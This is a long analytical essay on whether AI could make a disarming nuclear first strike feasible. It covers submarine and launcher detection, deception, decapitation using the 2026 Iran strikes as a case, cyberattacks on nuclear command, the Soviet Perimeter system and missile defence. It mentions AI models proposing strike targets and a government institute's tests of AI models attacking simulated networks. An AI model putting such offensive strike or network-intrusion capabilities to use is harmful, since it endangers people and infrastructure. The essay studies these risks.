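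Deep water makes submarines easier to hear from far away. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again lower down as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slowest layer, so they can stay trapped there and travel long distances with little loss. During the Cold War, the United States laid underwater microphones to exploit this and could detect Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away. The microphones gave only a rough position, so aircraft and attack submarines then had to find the target.

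For a time, the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines extremely well. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines that carried them had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American attack submarines could wait for them. The Americans sometimes followed a missile submarine for its whole patrol. They followed so closely that at least three collisions occurred in 1970 alone. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled knowing exactly where every Soviet submarine was, by hull number.

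So a submarine force has been vulnerable before without its owner knowing. Lieber and Press add that the Soviet Union discovered the problem in the late 1960s but took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. It built submarines whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home. Soviet ships and aircraft could protect the submarines in these areas, which Western navies called bastions, and the water there was too shallow for the long-distance sound channel. The US Navy responded with ships that towed long lines of microphones and with sensors it could lay near the bastions at short notice.

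The Soviet case doesn't show that modern submarines are vulnerable. Pimpale, whose argument for AI-enabled first strikes depends partly on finding submarines, thinks the United States can no longer track Russian or Chinese ones with high confidence. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), complained that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The ISSF reviewer similarly said that Lieber and Press's article shows how vulnerable submarines were and could be, but not how vulnerable they are now. Chinese submarines may be the exception, since Lieber and Press cite experts who thought in 2017 that they would remain for decades too noisy to be safe.

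Some simple arithmetic shows why quiet submarines are so troublesome. If sound spreads out evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A submarine that gives off a quarter of the sound power is therefore audible at only half the range. Each microphone then covers a quarter of the area, and the hunter needs four times as many. To cover an area A with sensors of range R takes at least:

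N = A / (πR²)

Suppose Westmark's submarines patrol ten million square kilometres of ocean, an area about the size of Europe. Norland needs about 8,000 sensors to cover that area if each can hear a submarine at 20 kilometres, and about 32,000 if each can hear one at only ten. Sound does not spread this evenly, and it carries much further in the deep channel, but the number of sensors needed still rises steeply as their range falls.

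AI could help by detecting fainter signals. Software that recognised a submarine from a signal four times fainter would double the detection range and cut the number of sensors needed to a quarter. Horowitz mentions a US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, that sought to build large sets of ocean data and train software to track better than people can. However, software can extract only so much from a recording. A computer can bring out a steady hum by averaging over time, but halving the weakest hum it can detect requires about four times as much recording. Longer averaging is also harder because the submarine and the merchant ships move during the recording.

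### Wakes, lasers and underwater drones

Pimpale expects a combination of better sonar, magnetic and heat sensors, satellites and underwater drones, rather than any single invention, to make the oceans transparent. He gives most weight to satellites because they could search the whole ocean without a known starting point. He accepts that several of these methods face hard physical limits. These limits matter a great deal because a missile submarine can usually stay deep and move slowly.

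Radar from a satellite cannot see a submerged submarine, since seawater absorbs radio waves of that kind almost immediately. It can only look for changes on the surface. The obvious one is a wake like a ship's, but this fades rapidly as the submarine goes deeper. In the standard theory of waves, the strongest part of the wake shrinks by a factor of:

e^(−gh/U²)

Here h is the submarine's depth, U its speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At a depth of 50 metres and a speed of 20 knots, about 1 per cent of the wave remains. At 100 metres and the same speed, about one part in 10,000 remains. For a submarine patrolling at five knots and 50 metres, the fraction has more than 30 zeros after the decimal point, so no software could detect this kind of wake.

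A submarine also disturbs the boundary between the warm upper water and the colder, denser water below. This can create slow underwater waves, which sometimes alter the roughness or temperature of the surface. The formula above doesn't rule these out, and they are a more serious possibility. But tides and currents make similar patterns all the time. Strong wind roughens the sea and hides the patterns, while a flat calm gives the radar very little to measure. AI is good at recognising faint patterns in a confusing background if it has enough examples to learn from. A navy can easily record the wakes of its own submarines, but it can't label images of enemy wakes without already knowing where the enemy submarines were.

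Lidar, which uses pulses of laser light instead of radio waves, can look below the surface, but water absorbs the light. In clear open ocean, green light loses about half its strength every 15 metres. For a submarine at a depth of 100 metres, the pulse must travel 200 metres down and back, which leaves about one part in 10,000 of the light, even before counting what scatters or misses. For a submarine at 200 metres, about one part in 100 million is left. Coastal water is far murkier, and thick cloud blocks a satellite's laser completely. Lidar might therefore detect a submarine near the surface, such as one that has come up to receive radio orders, which gives other submarines a good reason to stay deep.

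Magnetic sensors detect the distortion a steel hull makes in the earth's magnetic field, but the distortion falls with the cube of the distance. An instrument 1,000 times more sensitive would have only ten times the range, and natural changes in the field might prevent even that. Press puts some hope in quantum sensors, which make very fine measurements using the behaviour of individual atoms or particles. He reports that even sceptics expect fairly mature versions in roughly a decade. Pimpale's most exotic suggestion is to detect neutrinos from the submarine's reactor. Neutrinos pass easily through the sea, but they are hard to detect because they also pass through almost any detector.

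Underwater drones could avoid the hardest part of the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves. American submarines used this method against Soviet ones. Horowitz doubts that drones could do it reliably. A small vehicle can carry only a limited power supply, and it has to be quiet enough to avoid detection. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so when a nuclear-powered submarine doubles its speed, the drone, which usually runs on a battery, needs about eight times the power to keep up.

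The drone also has to report what it has found. Radio barely works underwater. Sound carries little data and may reveal the drone. If the drone surfaces to use a satellite, it may lose its target. Horowitz thinks that even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known bottlenecks, would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and miniature electronics as well as better AI.

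Pimpale argues that AI would also improve the sensors, by doing much of the research and design. He estimates that, if AI also removed the bottlenecks in manufacturing, a state could within two to four years make the ocean transparent enough to find its rival's submarines, before the rival could redesign them. He calls his analysis qualitative and considers mass-producing the sensors more uncertain than the science. Combining weak sensors can work better than using any one alone, but only if each detects some trace of the target, and most may detect nothing from a slow, deep submarine. The rival could also change where, how deep and how fast its existing submarines sail without waiting for a redesign.

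The difficulty also depends on which country is searching. Pimpale notes that an American attacker would know roughly where Chinese submarines were, because they patrol in protected waters, but would have to search there against Chinese opposition. China would have to search the deep ocean for American submarines. He argues that an attacker might accept missing a few if it also had excellent missile defences, but those are a separate and equally uncertain requirement. In 2026 Horowitz still thought it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how better algorithms would affect nuclear stability.

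### Can the target fool the search?

A country searching for missiles cannot assume that their owner will keep behaving as it has in the past. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. The scholar Paul Bracken thinks the hunters are gaining, and that data analysis, computer vision and drones are making the search "faster, cheaper, and better". The owners can respond by building quieter submarines, guarding the waters where the submarines patrol, jamming radar, blinding satellites, avoiding using the radio and moving launchers between satellite passes.

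Decoys help the defender by multiplying the targets an attacker must hit. If Russia gave each of its 198 mobile launchers four convincing decoys, an attacker would have 990 targets. At Geist and Lohn's lowest figure of three warheads per target, it would need 2,970 warheads. Cheap dummies would not be convincing, because a decoy has to move like a 100-ton vehicle, produce the right radar and heat signatures, and travel with a plausible escort. At sea, a small vehicle could play a submarine's recorded sounds, but if real submarines are nearly silent, a loud decoy will look suspicious.

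Lieber and Press expect states that hunt for nuclear forces to have the advantage over states that hide them, because the hunters are usually richer and what they learn from building sensors helps them defeat countermeasures. Many countermeasures also create new problems. Avoiding coastal roads hides launchers from offshore drones but confines them to a smaller area inland. Extra guards may show the enemy which sites matter, and radio silence makes it easier to cut a crew off from its commanders. These arguments are strong when the United States faces North Korea but weaker when it faces China, which is also rich and builds advanced sensors.

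Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study on AI and nuclear war, disagrees more fundamentally. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), *Military Deception*, had already argued that technologies of misdirection were defeating the long-standing ambition to see everything on the battlefield. In his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist develops the idea of a "fog-of-war machine". Karadeniz (2025), in a review with the same title, explains that this is a system of deception rather than a single device. It combines AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks against radar to give the enemy a consistent but wrong picture.

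Consistency matters because an attacker with several sensors can check one against another. Suppose a decoy has an even chance of fooling each of three things: radar, a heat sensor and someone listening to the radio. If the three are independent, it fools all of them only one time in eight. A system that coordinates the fakes could fool all three much more often. The defender's job is also easier in one respect, because the defender only has to create enough doubt, while the attacker needs to be nearly certain about almost every target. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with the expectation that AI will make disarming strikes more reliable, and notes that if he is right, AI could help deterrence survive.

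According to Karadeniz, Geist also makes a philosophical argument. He thinks the problem of reasoning under uncertainty makes total awareness impossible, so more sensors alone would not achieve it. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), an admiring review of the book, states the practical conclusion in its title.

Press replies that more data may well be the answer. He accepts that early algorithms were easy to fool, but argues that machine learning, which finds subtle patterns in noise, should improve as the hunters record more submarines and launchers. Geist's argument would fail if software trained on those recordings could detect small errors that the makers of decoys couldn't remove, or if the attacker didn't have to judge appearances at all. A drone that followed a submarine from port would not need to distinguish it from a decoy that appeared later, and Long and Green raise the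 possibility of hiding a tracking device on a launcher.

AI's ability to find these forces depends heavily on its training data. Peacetime recordings mostly show peacetime behaviour, and a sensible government would save its best deceptions for a war. Software trained on ten years of routine patrols might then face deceptions missing from that data in wartime, when a mistake would matter most. This favours the defender if the deceptions work, but the defender can't easily find out whether they do, because it can't test them against the enemy's secret software. Press says that even people who doubt AI can find nuclear forces concede that the operators will be less confident their forces can survive.

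## Could an attacker stop the order to retaliate?

Even a missile that no enemy can find is useless if nobody orders its crew to fire it. Norland could therefore leave some of Westmark's weapons alone and attack its nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures that together produce a launch order.

### From the warning to the launch

Most nuclear states would retaliate in a broadly similar way. Satellites or radars detect incoming missiles, and officers at a warning centre check that the reports are genuine. They contact the leader, who talks to advisers and chooses a response. A command centre turns the choice into a coded order and sends it by several routes. Weapons crews check the code and launch. An attacker could try to blind the satellites, kill the leader, destroy the command centre or jam the radio signals.

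The interruption can be short if other weapons are about to destroy the missiles anyway. Suppose Norland's missiles take F minutes to arrive, Westmark needs W minutes to detect and confirm the attack, and sending the order and firing takes L minutes. Westmark's president then has this long to decide:

D = F − W − L

If the attacking missiles take 30 minutes to reach Westmark's silos, the warning takes 10 and launching a response takes 5, Westmark's leader has 15 minutes to decide. But a missile fired from a submarine near the coast might kill him 10 minutes into the attack. If his deputy then needs 20 minutes to find out that she is in charge and reach a working command post, the silos will be destroyed before she can give an order.

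The same delay achieves almost nothing against a submarine at sea, because its crew can wait for the deputy to restore contact. Norland would have to keep the submarine cut off until Norland's forces had found and sunk it. A brief decapitation therefore threatens weapons that depend on quick launch much more than weapons that depend on concealment. China may fall between these cases. Most of its warheads are in storage, so its leaders might need working communications for many hours before they could retaliate in strength.

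### One leader or many

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the authority passes to a successor if the president dies. Russia's president probably needs a second official's signature. Concentrating authority this way makes it hard for a rogue officer to start a war, but it also means that an attacker trying to prevent retaliation would have very few people to kill.

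Alternatively, a state can let launch authority pass to subordinates if its leaders are lost. Each British prime minister writes a letter of instructions for submarine commanders to open if they conclude the government no longer exists. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military commanders in various circumstances.

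A simple calculation shows what delegation buys and what it costs. Suppose n people can each order a launch, Norland has a chance p of killing or isolating each one, and each has a small chance q of launching by mistake or without permission during a crisis. If these chances are independent:

Chance of silencing everyone = pⁿ

Chance of at least one wrongful launch = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Let p be 90 per cent and q one in 1,000. With a single leader, Norland has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the order, and the chance of a wrongful launch is 0.1 per cent. With ten people, the figures are 35 per cent and 1 per cent. With 30, Norland's chance of stopping the order falls to about 4 per cent, but Westmark has about a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by accident in each crisis.

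The numbers are invented, and real officials' fates are not independent. One bomb can kill a whole cabinet if it meets in one room, and one false report can mislead every commander who receives it. Passing down the authority to launch only after the leaders are lost is much safer than letting ten people fire whenever they like. But somebody then has to confirm that the leaders are lost, perhaps within minutes and with much of the telephone network down.

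### The killing of Iran's leader

Recent evidence on decapitation comes mainly from Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The defence minister, the army chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, died the same day. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* credits AI with a "frictionless decapitation" and warns that the same technology is on its way to the nuclear arsenal.

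AI certainly helped to plan the wider campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react. The best-known tool is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from satellites and other sources. It includes Anthropic's AI model, Claude. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

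The evidence that AI found Khamenei is much weaker. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026, Newsweek) lists him among the targets struck with Maven's help, but doesn't explain how Maven helped. President Trump said Khamenei had been unable to avoid "our Intelligence and Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems", a phrase that need not refer to AI. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* notes that the missiles that killed him were Israeli. The most detailed account, *CIA closely watched Khamenei for months before fatal strikes in Iran* (Liptak, Treene and colleagues, 2026, CNN), doesn't mention AI. Software may well have sorted some of the intelligence, since that is what Maven does, but no official has said that it did.

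According to CNN's sources, American and Israeli agencies spent months learning where Khamenei lived, whom he met, how he communicated and where he might hide. They then learned that he and other senior officials would be at one compound in Tehran on a Saturday morning. The attackers had planned to strike at night but changed the plan to catch the meeting. The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), a New York Times report, adds that Iran's leaders had failed to take adequate precautions although the United States and Israel were visibly preparing for war.

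Such openings are rare. Israel's defence minister said after the 12-day war of June 2025 that Israel never got an opportunity to strike Khamenei during the fighting. An attacker planning a disarming nuclear strike would need the leaders to gather at a time when it had also located nearly every submarine and mobile launcher. In Iran, the attackers could move the whole operation by several hours to suit one meeting, and lost little by doing so.

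A more careful leader is harder to find. Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026) relays a report in The Times of London about Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba. By August, Israeli and American intelligence were relying on spies and leakers inside Iran to work out where he was, and even whether he had survived the strike that killed his father. AI can search millions of intercepted calls, but it can't find the voice of someone who never uses a phone. Living like this would be awkward for a nuclear leader, though, because his warning officers must be able to reach him.

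### Iran kept firing

Killing Khamenei did not stop Iran from retaliating. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026) explains that a former head of the Revolutionary Guards had split the force's command into 31 cells, each able to fight alone if the enemy destroyed the others. Within days of the first strikes, Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets across the Middle East. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the units were following "general instructions given to them in advance".

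Iranian forces also kept attacking when the government wanted them to stop. On 6 March, the interim leadership council agreed to halt attacks on neighbouring countries unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. The next day, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries for Iranian attacks on them. *Iranian President Apologizes to Neighbors and Rejects U.S. Surrender Demand* (Tag, 2026) reports his explanation that the loss of the supreme leader and senior commanders had left the forces with a kind of "fire at will" authority. Missiles and drones still flew towards Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on the day of the apology.

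Pezeshkian had an obvious reason to blame confusion for attacks that had angered the whole region, so his account calls for some caution. Stephen N R points out in *Iran apologises for strikes on Gulf states, but attacks continue* that the Revolutionary Guards normally answer to the supreme leader rather than the elected government. Some commanders may have received the council's order and ignored it. But it would make little difference to anyone trying to end a nuclear war whether the crews had missed the order or disobeyed it.

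The Iranian case also shows that confirming a leader's death can be slow. Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026) recounts that Iranian officials at first insisted Khamenei had survived, and that state television announced his death only the next morning. The officials may have known earlier and hidden it. But if a nuclear state's plan to retaliate depends on someone confirming that the leader is dead, a night's delay would be too long.

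### Why Iran is a poor guide to nuclear war

Judged by whether it prevented retaliation, as a nuclear attacker would have to judge it, the decapitation strike on Iran failed within days. The attackers could tolerate this failure because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Tag reports that by 7 March, Iran's retaliation and the wider fighting had killed six American service members and roughly a dozen people in Israel. If Iran had possessed one working nuclear missile, a single cell following its advance instructions could have killed hundreds of thousands.

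The preparations would also have been much more dangerous against a nuclear power. The United States sent two aircraft carriers and hundreds of jets, tankers, ships and submarines to the region over several weeks, and CNN notes that Iran could see them coming. Washington used the build-up as pressure in negotiations. A nuclear rival that saw such a force gathering would probably send its submarines to sea, disperse its mobile launchers and separate its leaders, which would undo much of the attacker's advantage before the war began. On the day of the attack, two hours and five minutes passed between the Israeli jets' take-off and the missiles' impact, about four times the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

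Fast targeting also did not bring a quick victory. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month. By July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper was telling Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

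The case does show that two capable intelligence services could kill a heavily guarded leader and several of his most senior commanders in one morning. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing have presumably noticed, and they don't need to believe that AI was responsible to worry that their own movements could be tracked. A worried leader may loosen the controls on his nuclear weapons.

### What faster targeting would add

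Planning a complicated set of strikes used to take days or weeks. The Decoder cites academics who say AI now cuts this to minutes or seconds. The extra speed matters little against fixed targets in a nuclear war, because a state that wanted to destroy its rival's main command bunkers would have planned the attack years in advance. Speed would be more useful against a president in a car or an airborne command post, if the attacker had a weapon close enough to arrive before the target moved on.

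Faster planning also leaves less time to catch mistakes. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, and cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. A bombing campaign with 1,000 targets can succeed despite some wrong addresses, though the results may be appalling. But a single wrong address could make a decapitation strike fail by leaving alive the official who orders the retaliation.

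AI might also help a government to predict an enemy launch and try to prevent it. American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping missiles before they leave the ground, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. The New Republic reports that one contractor's prediction software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were correct. That accuracy might be very useful for deciding where to point a satellite, but it would be far too low to justify attacking another country's nuclear forces, even if the software did as well on nuclear launches despite having no past examples of them.

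These methods are hard to tell apart from preparations for a first strike. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists made this complaint about the first Trump administration's missile defence review, which counted attacks on enemy launchers as part of defence. She expected Russia and China to reject that description. In Jervis's terms, such a capability is offensive.

### Hacking the chain of command

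A cyberattack on nuclear command and control could in principle block the order without killing anyone. It might also be hard to trace.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new AI models, has had Claude Mythos Preview and later models attack simulated corporate networks. Mythos Preview completed one such attack from start to finish in some of its attempts.

A company's network is easier to attack than a nuclear command system. It is normally connected to the internet, runs common software with well-documented weaknesses, and gives staff many ways to let an intruder in by accident. Military planners try to keep nuclear command systems off public networks, and some of the equipment is old or built for a single purpose. An AI model trained on plenty of material about office software may have had almost none about this equipment. Attackers in a test can also retry after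 failing, whereas Norland would have to succeed at a chosen minute, on equipment it could not rehearse on, without Westmark noticing the intrusion beforehand.

An attacker would also have to block every route the order could take. If Westmark can send its order by five independent routes and Norland has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, the chance of blocking all five is only 59 per cent. But if the five routes share faulty software, one flaw could disable them all, and AI might excel at finding such flaws.

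Disconnecting a system from the internet does not guarantee its safety. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged machinery at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant even though the plant's systems were offline. But the worm had months to spread and do its damage, and the attackers did not need it to disable every machine at once. Stuxnet is therefore better evidence that an attacker can get into an isolated system than that one could disable an entire nuclear force at a chosen moment.

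People may still be tempted to use such a weapon. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody dies in a war game, so the real percentages might be much lower. But a state that finds an intruder in its command system can't know whether the intruder is spying or preparing for war.

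### Firing before the leaders die

Launch on warning protects the order to retaliate as well as the silos, because the leader gives the order while still alive. In the earlier example, Westmark's president had ten minutes before the submarine missile arrived, and the warning alone took all ten. To be sure of giving the order himself, he would have to decide on less evidence than his officers wanted.

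False alarms make this dangerous. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that an officer who had learned to trust an AI system might not overrule it. They acknowledge the argument that better AI could also reduce the number of false alarms. But developers would have to train the software largely on simulations, because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks.

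Delegating launch authority removes the need to hurry, since killing the president no longer prevents retaliation. Its weakness is that a cyberattack or an ordinary breakdown can cut off communications just as a decapitation strike would. If Westmark's submarine commanders may fire once they have heard nothing for a set time, Norland could trigger a launch by jamming their radios, even if it meant the jamming only as a warning. A solar storm or a technician's mistake could do the same. A long waiting period makes such an accident less likely, but it suits submarines better than silos, whose crews don't have time to wait when under attack.

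### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders, who feared an American decapitation strike in the early 1980s, built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, that combined delegation with automation. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, someone first had to switch it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

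In this account, a person still made the final decision. In others, the machine could have launched the missiles by itself, which is also what Goldstein and Salib mean by a "dead hand". Moscow has not published the design, so outsiders depend heavily on what former officials remember. Schwartz and Horowitz's paper mixes the two versions. Its abstract cites Perimeter as an example of an automated launch system, but the main text calls it semi-autonomous and says the official in the bunker takes the last step.

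A faulty sensor and a broken cable would together start a nuclear war if the system needed no human approval, while an official in the bunker, however frightened, could still decide not to launch. Requiring signs of both an explosion and a dead link makes a false alarm less likely than relying on one signal. If each signal had a one-in-1,000 chance of being false during a crisis and the two were independent, both would be false one time in a million. But a single accident, such as a terrorist bomb or the explosion of one of the country's own warheads near a communications centre, could produce both signals.

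Perimeter would have made it nearly pointless to kill the Soviet leadership with nuclear weapons, since the explosions would have met one of the system's two conditions for transferring launch authority. It would have been less useful against conventional missiles of the kind that killed Khamenei, or against a purely electronic attack, because neither causes a nuclear explosion. A government worried about such attacks could drop the requirement for an explosion, but then a broken cable alone would transfer the authority to launch.

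It may also have reduced the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own automatic system based on AI, because new weapons leave too little time for a president to respond. Their argument is weakened by the submarines at sea, which already guarantee retaliation after a delay. China, France, Britain and the United States have all committed to limiting AI's role in nuclear decisions.

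### Do automated threats frighten people more?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin gives NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the second, he says that Russia will immediately use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO does so. Some respondents read that he would give the order, and others read that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

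They ran the experiment three times in Britain. The first sample was 800 members of the public in September 2023, who all read the vague warning and then one of the two explicit threats. The second was about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, who read milder wording without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third was 117 members of Parliament in October 2024, who read all three versions.

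In the first study, 35 per cent of public respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line after the vague warning. That share rose to 56 per cent when the threat was explicit, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The table shows the additional effect of automating an explicit threat.

| Effect of automation | Public, first study | Public, second study | Members of Parliament |
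|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Reluctance to cross Russia's line | "Strongly opposed" rises from 10.9% to 20% | No significant change | Up 0.18 on a seven-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the least dramatic. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not a machine was in charge, but automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when there was no human to bargain with, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. The difference on the seven-point scale is small,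 and Schwartz and Horowitz tested only for a change in the predicted direction. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their shorter article (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), states that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but the answers from members of Parliament support only the second claim.

The imagined system also differs from Perimeter in its purpose. It would start a nuclear war in response to conventional missiles, to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack. Most people already find that kind of retaliation believable, so automation might add less to its credibility. But it could add a lot if Norland destroyed most of Westmark's missiles and spared its cities. Westmark's president might then decide not to retaliate, because Norland could still destroy the cities. An automatic system would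 take that choice away from him, so Norland would have to expect retaliation.

Norland would first have to know about the system. The respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the Russian machine was switched on. A real government would have much less evidence, because its rival could announce a system it had never built, or build one and keep it secret.

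## Would striking first guarantee victory?

Even if AI could find most of a rival's weapons and delay the order to fire them, the attacker would still have to destroy almost all of them on the same day. That would be hard to guarantee, as simple arithmetic suggests.

### The chance of destroying everything

The same arithmetic applies to destroying weapons as to silencing officials. If Norland has an independent chance p of destroying each of n weapons, its chance of destroying them all is pⁿ.

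If Norland has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99 per cent per target, the chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent. Norland would need about 99.9 per cent per target to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100. Russia's silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines add up to 337 targets, and an attacker with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each would still have a 29 per cent chance of missing at least one.

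Real failures are often connected, though. The same software might search for every launcher, so a decoy that works once could work everywhere. Suppose Norland's plan has a nine in ten chance of being sound, in which case each target has a 99.9 per cent chance of being destroyed. Otherwise, an unnoticed flaw lowers that chance to 51 per cent. Norland still destroys 95 per cent of the targets on average, but the range of outcomes is very different.

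| 100 targets, 95% destroyed on average | Independent failures | Shared flaw one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying all 100 | 0.6% | 81% |
| Chance that 20 or more survive | About one in ten million | 10% |

Norland's generals could honestly tell their president that a first strike would probably destroy all of Westmark's weapons. They would also have to tell her that there was a one-in-ten chance of leaving about half of them intact, and that they couldn't know beforehand which would happen. Westmark has a strong reason to try to create a flaw that would make the strike fail in this way.

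### How many warheads would deter?

Missile defence would let Norland miss a few weapons. If Westmark has 300 warheads, Norland's strike destroys 95 per cent of them, and its defences stop 80 per cent of the rest, the number that land is:

300 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 3

Three is only an average. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', there is about a 5 per cent chance that none lands and an 8 per cent chance that six or more do. But warheads tend to survive in groups. Suppose Westmark carries all 300 on three submarines, and each submarine has a 5 per cent chance of escaping. The average is still three, but there is now an 86 per cent chance that none lands and a 14 per cent chance that about 20 or more do.

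Robert Jervis, whose work on offence and defence underlies much of this debate, thought a few warheads would be plenty to deter. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) he argued that once both sides can retaliate against cities, having more weapons than the rival brings little benefit. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities would be a catastrophic blunder. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, set a far higher standard: the ability to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. But he used that figure to decide how many weapons to buy, so it included a generous margin above the minimum needed to deter Moscow.

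The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disagrees with Jervis. In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), he accepts that nuclear war would be terrible for both sides, but argues that a leader who expects to lose fewer cities can run greater risks in a crisis. He says the weaker side knows this and tends to back down. In a 2013 study of 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises, Kroenig found that the state with more warheads was more likely to get its way. Also in 2013, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states.

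Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the same division in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the other 10 per cent would devastate the United States. American governments have long taken the opposite view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is hugely different from losing 20.

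Suffering three nuclear explosions would not be a victory for Norland, let alone a guaranteed one. Losing two cities is better than losing 20, but it is still unacceptable if Norland could avoid the war. Kroenig's evidence is about bargaining in crises, none of which ended in a disarming strike. His argument is strongest when a president expects a full-scale war anyway and wants only to reduce the number of warheads that hit the country.

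### The case for cheap interceptors

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could reduce the number of retaliatory missiles that land to almost nothing. He considers missile defence the part of a first strike that makes it viable, because it intercepts missiles that the other parts fail to destroy. His argument is mainly about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. In an article for AI Frontiers, he argues that AI could reverse this cost disadvantage by the mid-2030s.

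Aerospace companies spend much of their money on engineers and paperwork. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket firms, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and found that they spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales, legal work and administration. The prices of components include similar costs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. If the leading state's AI did most of this work, that state's costs would fall sharply while its rival's stayed the same. An interceptor might then cost $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million.

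The leader could then afford several layers of defence. Pimpale expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from about $70 million to $3 million, and each could carry dozens of small devices that collide with warheads in space. Lasers would help pick out the real warheads, because a pulse that vaporises a little of an object's surface pushes a light decoy off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead. Another 100,000 interceptors, costing about $20 billion in total, would wait in orbit to hit missiles while their engines were still burning.

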